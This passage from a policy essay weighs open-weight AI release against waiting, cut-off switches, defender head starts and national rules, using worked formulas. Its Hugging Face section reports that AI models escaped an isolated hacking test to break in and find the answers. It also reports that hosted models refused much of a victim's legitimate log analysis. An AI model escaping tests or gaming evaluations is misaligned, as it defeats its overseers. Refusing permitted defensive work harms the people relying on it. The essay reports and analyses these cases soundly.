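which exceeds 8 when r is greater than 1/6. So even a poor switch can justify releasing a model now, as long as the harm is moderate. For a benefit b per period, a probability p of harm and a cost H, the condition is

r > 1 − b/(pH)

If the harm is 600 instead of 60, r has to exceed 11/12. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) asks for a cost-benefit analysis before any release of weights, but calls it irresponsible to publish a model that could create weapons of mass destruction. The two positions are consistent, because only a nearly perfect switch is good enough for harm on that scale, and published weights have no switch.

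r is the product of three shares: how much of the harm is noticed in time, how much of that comes from people the cut-off reaches, and how much of that still depends on access to the model. Suppose these are 60%, 95% and 40%, with the last low because most of the harm comes from exploits, saved answers and student models that already exist. Then r is about 0.23 and release narrowly beats waiting, by 8.7 to 8. If only 20% of the harm still depends on access, r falls to 0.11 and waiting is better. Because the shares are multiplied, a very fast switch-off is worth little if the developer notices the problem late.

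Waiting wouldn't have prevented the harm that attackers would have done anyway with a rival's model, so that harm should be subtracted from the 60.

These results are clearest for all-or-nothing choices. Economists have argued over whether people should also hold back when they can choose how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people care strongly about keeping their benefits steady over time. Publishing weights is close to all-or-nothing, since nobody can publish half of a model as a trial, so the results for all-or-nothing choices apply to it fairly well.

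### Adopting a technology that may be dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without such uses appearing, people become more confident that none will, and it makes sense for more industries to adopt the technology.

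In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, half of the industries that have adopted the new technology can't switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more caution because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. The authors warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and changing any of these numbers would change the timetable.

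Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on use could correct this, and that it should be higher where switching back is less likely. If the same principle applied to model releases, a developer that publishes weights would pay more than one with a tested way to cut off access. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until people know more.

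However, the irreversibility in this model comes from users' dependence on AI. Its example is schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A developer can switch off a hosted model quickly, but a school that has rebuilt its courses around AI will buy another. A cut-off guarantee doesn't help with that kind of dependence, though a fallback model and regular practice in working without AI might.

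### If waiting doesn't reveal the truth

Waiting was worth 8 in the worked example only because the developer learned the truth without doing anything. Fisher and the OECD both stress that delay gains nothing if nobody learns from it. Without new information, a release in the second period would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so a sensible developer would never release and would get 0. Even irreversible release is worth more, at 6, so a pause in which nobody runs tests can be the worst choice.

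Suppose that tests during the wait catch a share s of harmful models and never flag a harmless one. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12(1 − s), so it beats irreversible release only if s exceeds 5/6. At s = 5/6, a model that passes has a 4% chance of being harmful, down from 20% before testing. As a rough standard for the evidence rule, a long delay isn't worthwhile if the tests are weak.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) criticises the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed however many of them use it. He calls this lab learning. The alternative is learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology, and sooner when more of them do.

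If learning by doing is the right description, a quick release can be the careful choice, as long as somebody can reverse it. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of people using the model. If we add a perfect switch, a trial with half of the users earns 5 in the first period and catches a harmful model half of the time, so it is worth 5 + 8 − 6 = 7. Releasing to everyone is worth the full 18. When adoption can't be reversed, Gans finds that a regulator who expects the technology to do more good than harm should slow down, while one who expects more harm than good may still allow some use in order to learn.

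AI developers learn both from laboratory tests and from releasing a model. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model writes exploits, but not how millions of people will use it or change their behaviour in response. This favours releasing a hosted model fairly early and monitoring it closely. But users of a hosted model can't retrain it, so a hosted release doesn't show what people could do by retraining it. The developer therefore has to get most of its evidence in the laboratory before publishing weights.

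OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows what such evidence might look like. The company delayed the model in July to run more safety tests, trained it for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other open models did about as well.

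OpenAI, though, set its own standard and judged whether it had met it. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. An evidence rule would need to apply one standard to all three developers and have someone else judge whether they met it. It would also need a safety margin for methods invented later.

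### Getting defences ready first

In the worked example, halving the harm from 60 to 30 raises the value of irreversible release from 6 to 12, more than the value of waiting. Unlike the other rules, defences work equally well against a leaked copy, a student model or a foreign competitor. Gans compares spending on them to insurance, and gives cybersecurity and tools against misinformation as examples. For biology, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders.

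A common version of the defence-first rule gives chosen defenders a model before everybody else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* sets out what this head start has to achieve. Defenders must finish putting their protection in place before attackers get a comparable model, and also before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate d, attackers succeed at an average rate a, and the public release comes after a time τ, the chance that the defenders are first is

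P = d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)τ))

If defenders need three months on average and attackers need five (roughly the time it took an open model to match Mythos 5 in AISI's tests), a two-month head start succeeds 41% of the time and a six-month one 60%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 62.5% of the time, because attackers don't wait for the public release. If defenders need a year instead, a six-month head start succeeds only 24% of the time. Helping defenders install fixes faster does more good than postponing the release.

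The formula treats the defence as one job that is either finished or not. A real rule would need a measure of readiness, such as the share of serious known flaws that software makers have fixed and the share of hospitals that have installed the fixes. It would also need an end date, or the slowest hospital could block a release for years.

### Open weights help defenders and researchers

People who oppose limits on open weights got their best example in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Over a weekend, it stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and searched for the answers, which they found in Hugging Face's database.

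Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company's team investigated the attack before knowing who was responsible. The team first gave hosted models the logs of more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

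Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own systems before they need it. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

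The providers' models could probably have done the work, but the providers couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests that Hugging Face could have supplied verifiable proof that the logs came from its own systems, so that a provider could make a narrow exception. (OpenMined develops technology for this purpose.) OpenAI later invited Hugging Face to join its programme for approved defenders. But ORF Middle East objects that no list of approved organisations can include every future victim, and that a company under attack has no time to apply. Providers could partly address this by letting any organisation verify itself in advance, although many small ones never will.

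The effect of such a rule would depend largely on its threshold. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and well behind the best closed models of that summer. Hugging Face would still have had GLM-5.2 to use under a rule that delayed only the most capable weights, but not under one that covered every model able to analyse an attack.

A more general argument is that withholding weights can hurt defenders most. In the basic version of the model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, well-funded attackers find a substitute for a restricted AI model after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43. A year after the AI model's completion, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so publishing the weights then would help the defenders more. But unskilled attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so they would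 gain nearly its full benefit from publication. These rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies the paper compares is best under some choice of rates.

Withholding weights also limits researchers, who need them to retrain a model, look inside it and repeat each other's experiments. A developer can give selected researchers access to the weights on its own machines. That keeps recall possible and allows most kinds of audit, but it lets the developer choose who examines its work.

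### A power to switch off can be abused

A government could use a cut-off guarantee to punish a company it dislikes or to silence a model that criticises it. OpenMined writes that the US government used a nominally voluntary review to delay releases by OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of setting it up. It cites reports that this is pushing some developers towards open weights, because nobody can pressure a provider into switching those off. Misusing a power to recall models could therefore lead to more open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

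The worked example gives a rough idea of how much abuse would outweigh the benefits of a switch. If the switch prevents half of the harm, releasing the model is worth 12. If a government wrongly switches off a harmless model before the second period with probability w, the average loss is 8w, so waiting is the better choice only when w exceeds one half. But the calculation leaves out the effect of the threat alone. A developer that fears a shutdown may change its model's answers to please officials, and nobody outside will notice.

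Lawmakers can limit the power by tying it to published triggers and making every order expire unless a court extends it, as ARI proposes. They can also bar the government from ordering the developer to delete the weights in an emergency. A mistaken order would then leave users without the model for some days, as with Fable 5, and the developer could restore it afterwards.

### Equal models may already be open

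Recalling a model achieves almost nothing if anyone can download an equally capable one, and a sensible rule would take this into account. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the relevant quantity as the additional risk of an open release, compared with closed models or existing technology. In the worked example, irreversible release is better than waiting once the additional harm falls below 50.

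The comparison has to concern a particular task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that a model may replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion without human help. The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If developers only had to show that a new model was at most 5% more useful to attackers than the best open one, ten releases in a row at that limit could make the best open model 63% more useful to attackers, even though each release passed. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with those that were open on a fixed date, and moving that date forward only when defenders have caught up.

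### One country's rule doesn't bind the others

American restrictions don't stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights, which anyone, including Americans, can then download. ORF Middle East argues that restrictions have moved the frontier instead of slowing it, and that most countries will have to build their cyber defences on open models.

Other governments have their own reasons to restrict models. OpenMined cites reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable systems. The EU's rules also cover foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but the EU can't use them to retrieve a file that someone has already downloaded. If governments ever agreed on hardware locks, these could restrict some copies abroad.

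Until more countries agree, a national rule mostly delays the spread of a capability. According to the delay formula, a well-funded foreign developer would be only months behind, and open models have recently lagged by a similar amount. A five-month delay is enough for a defender who has the model, starts at once and needs three months, but it does very little for a hospital that takes two years to replace its software.
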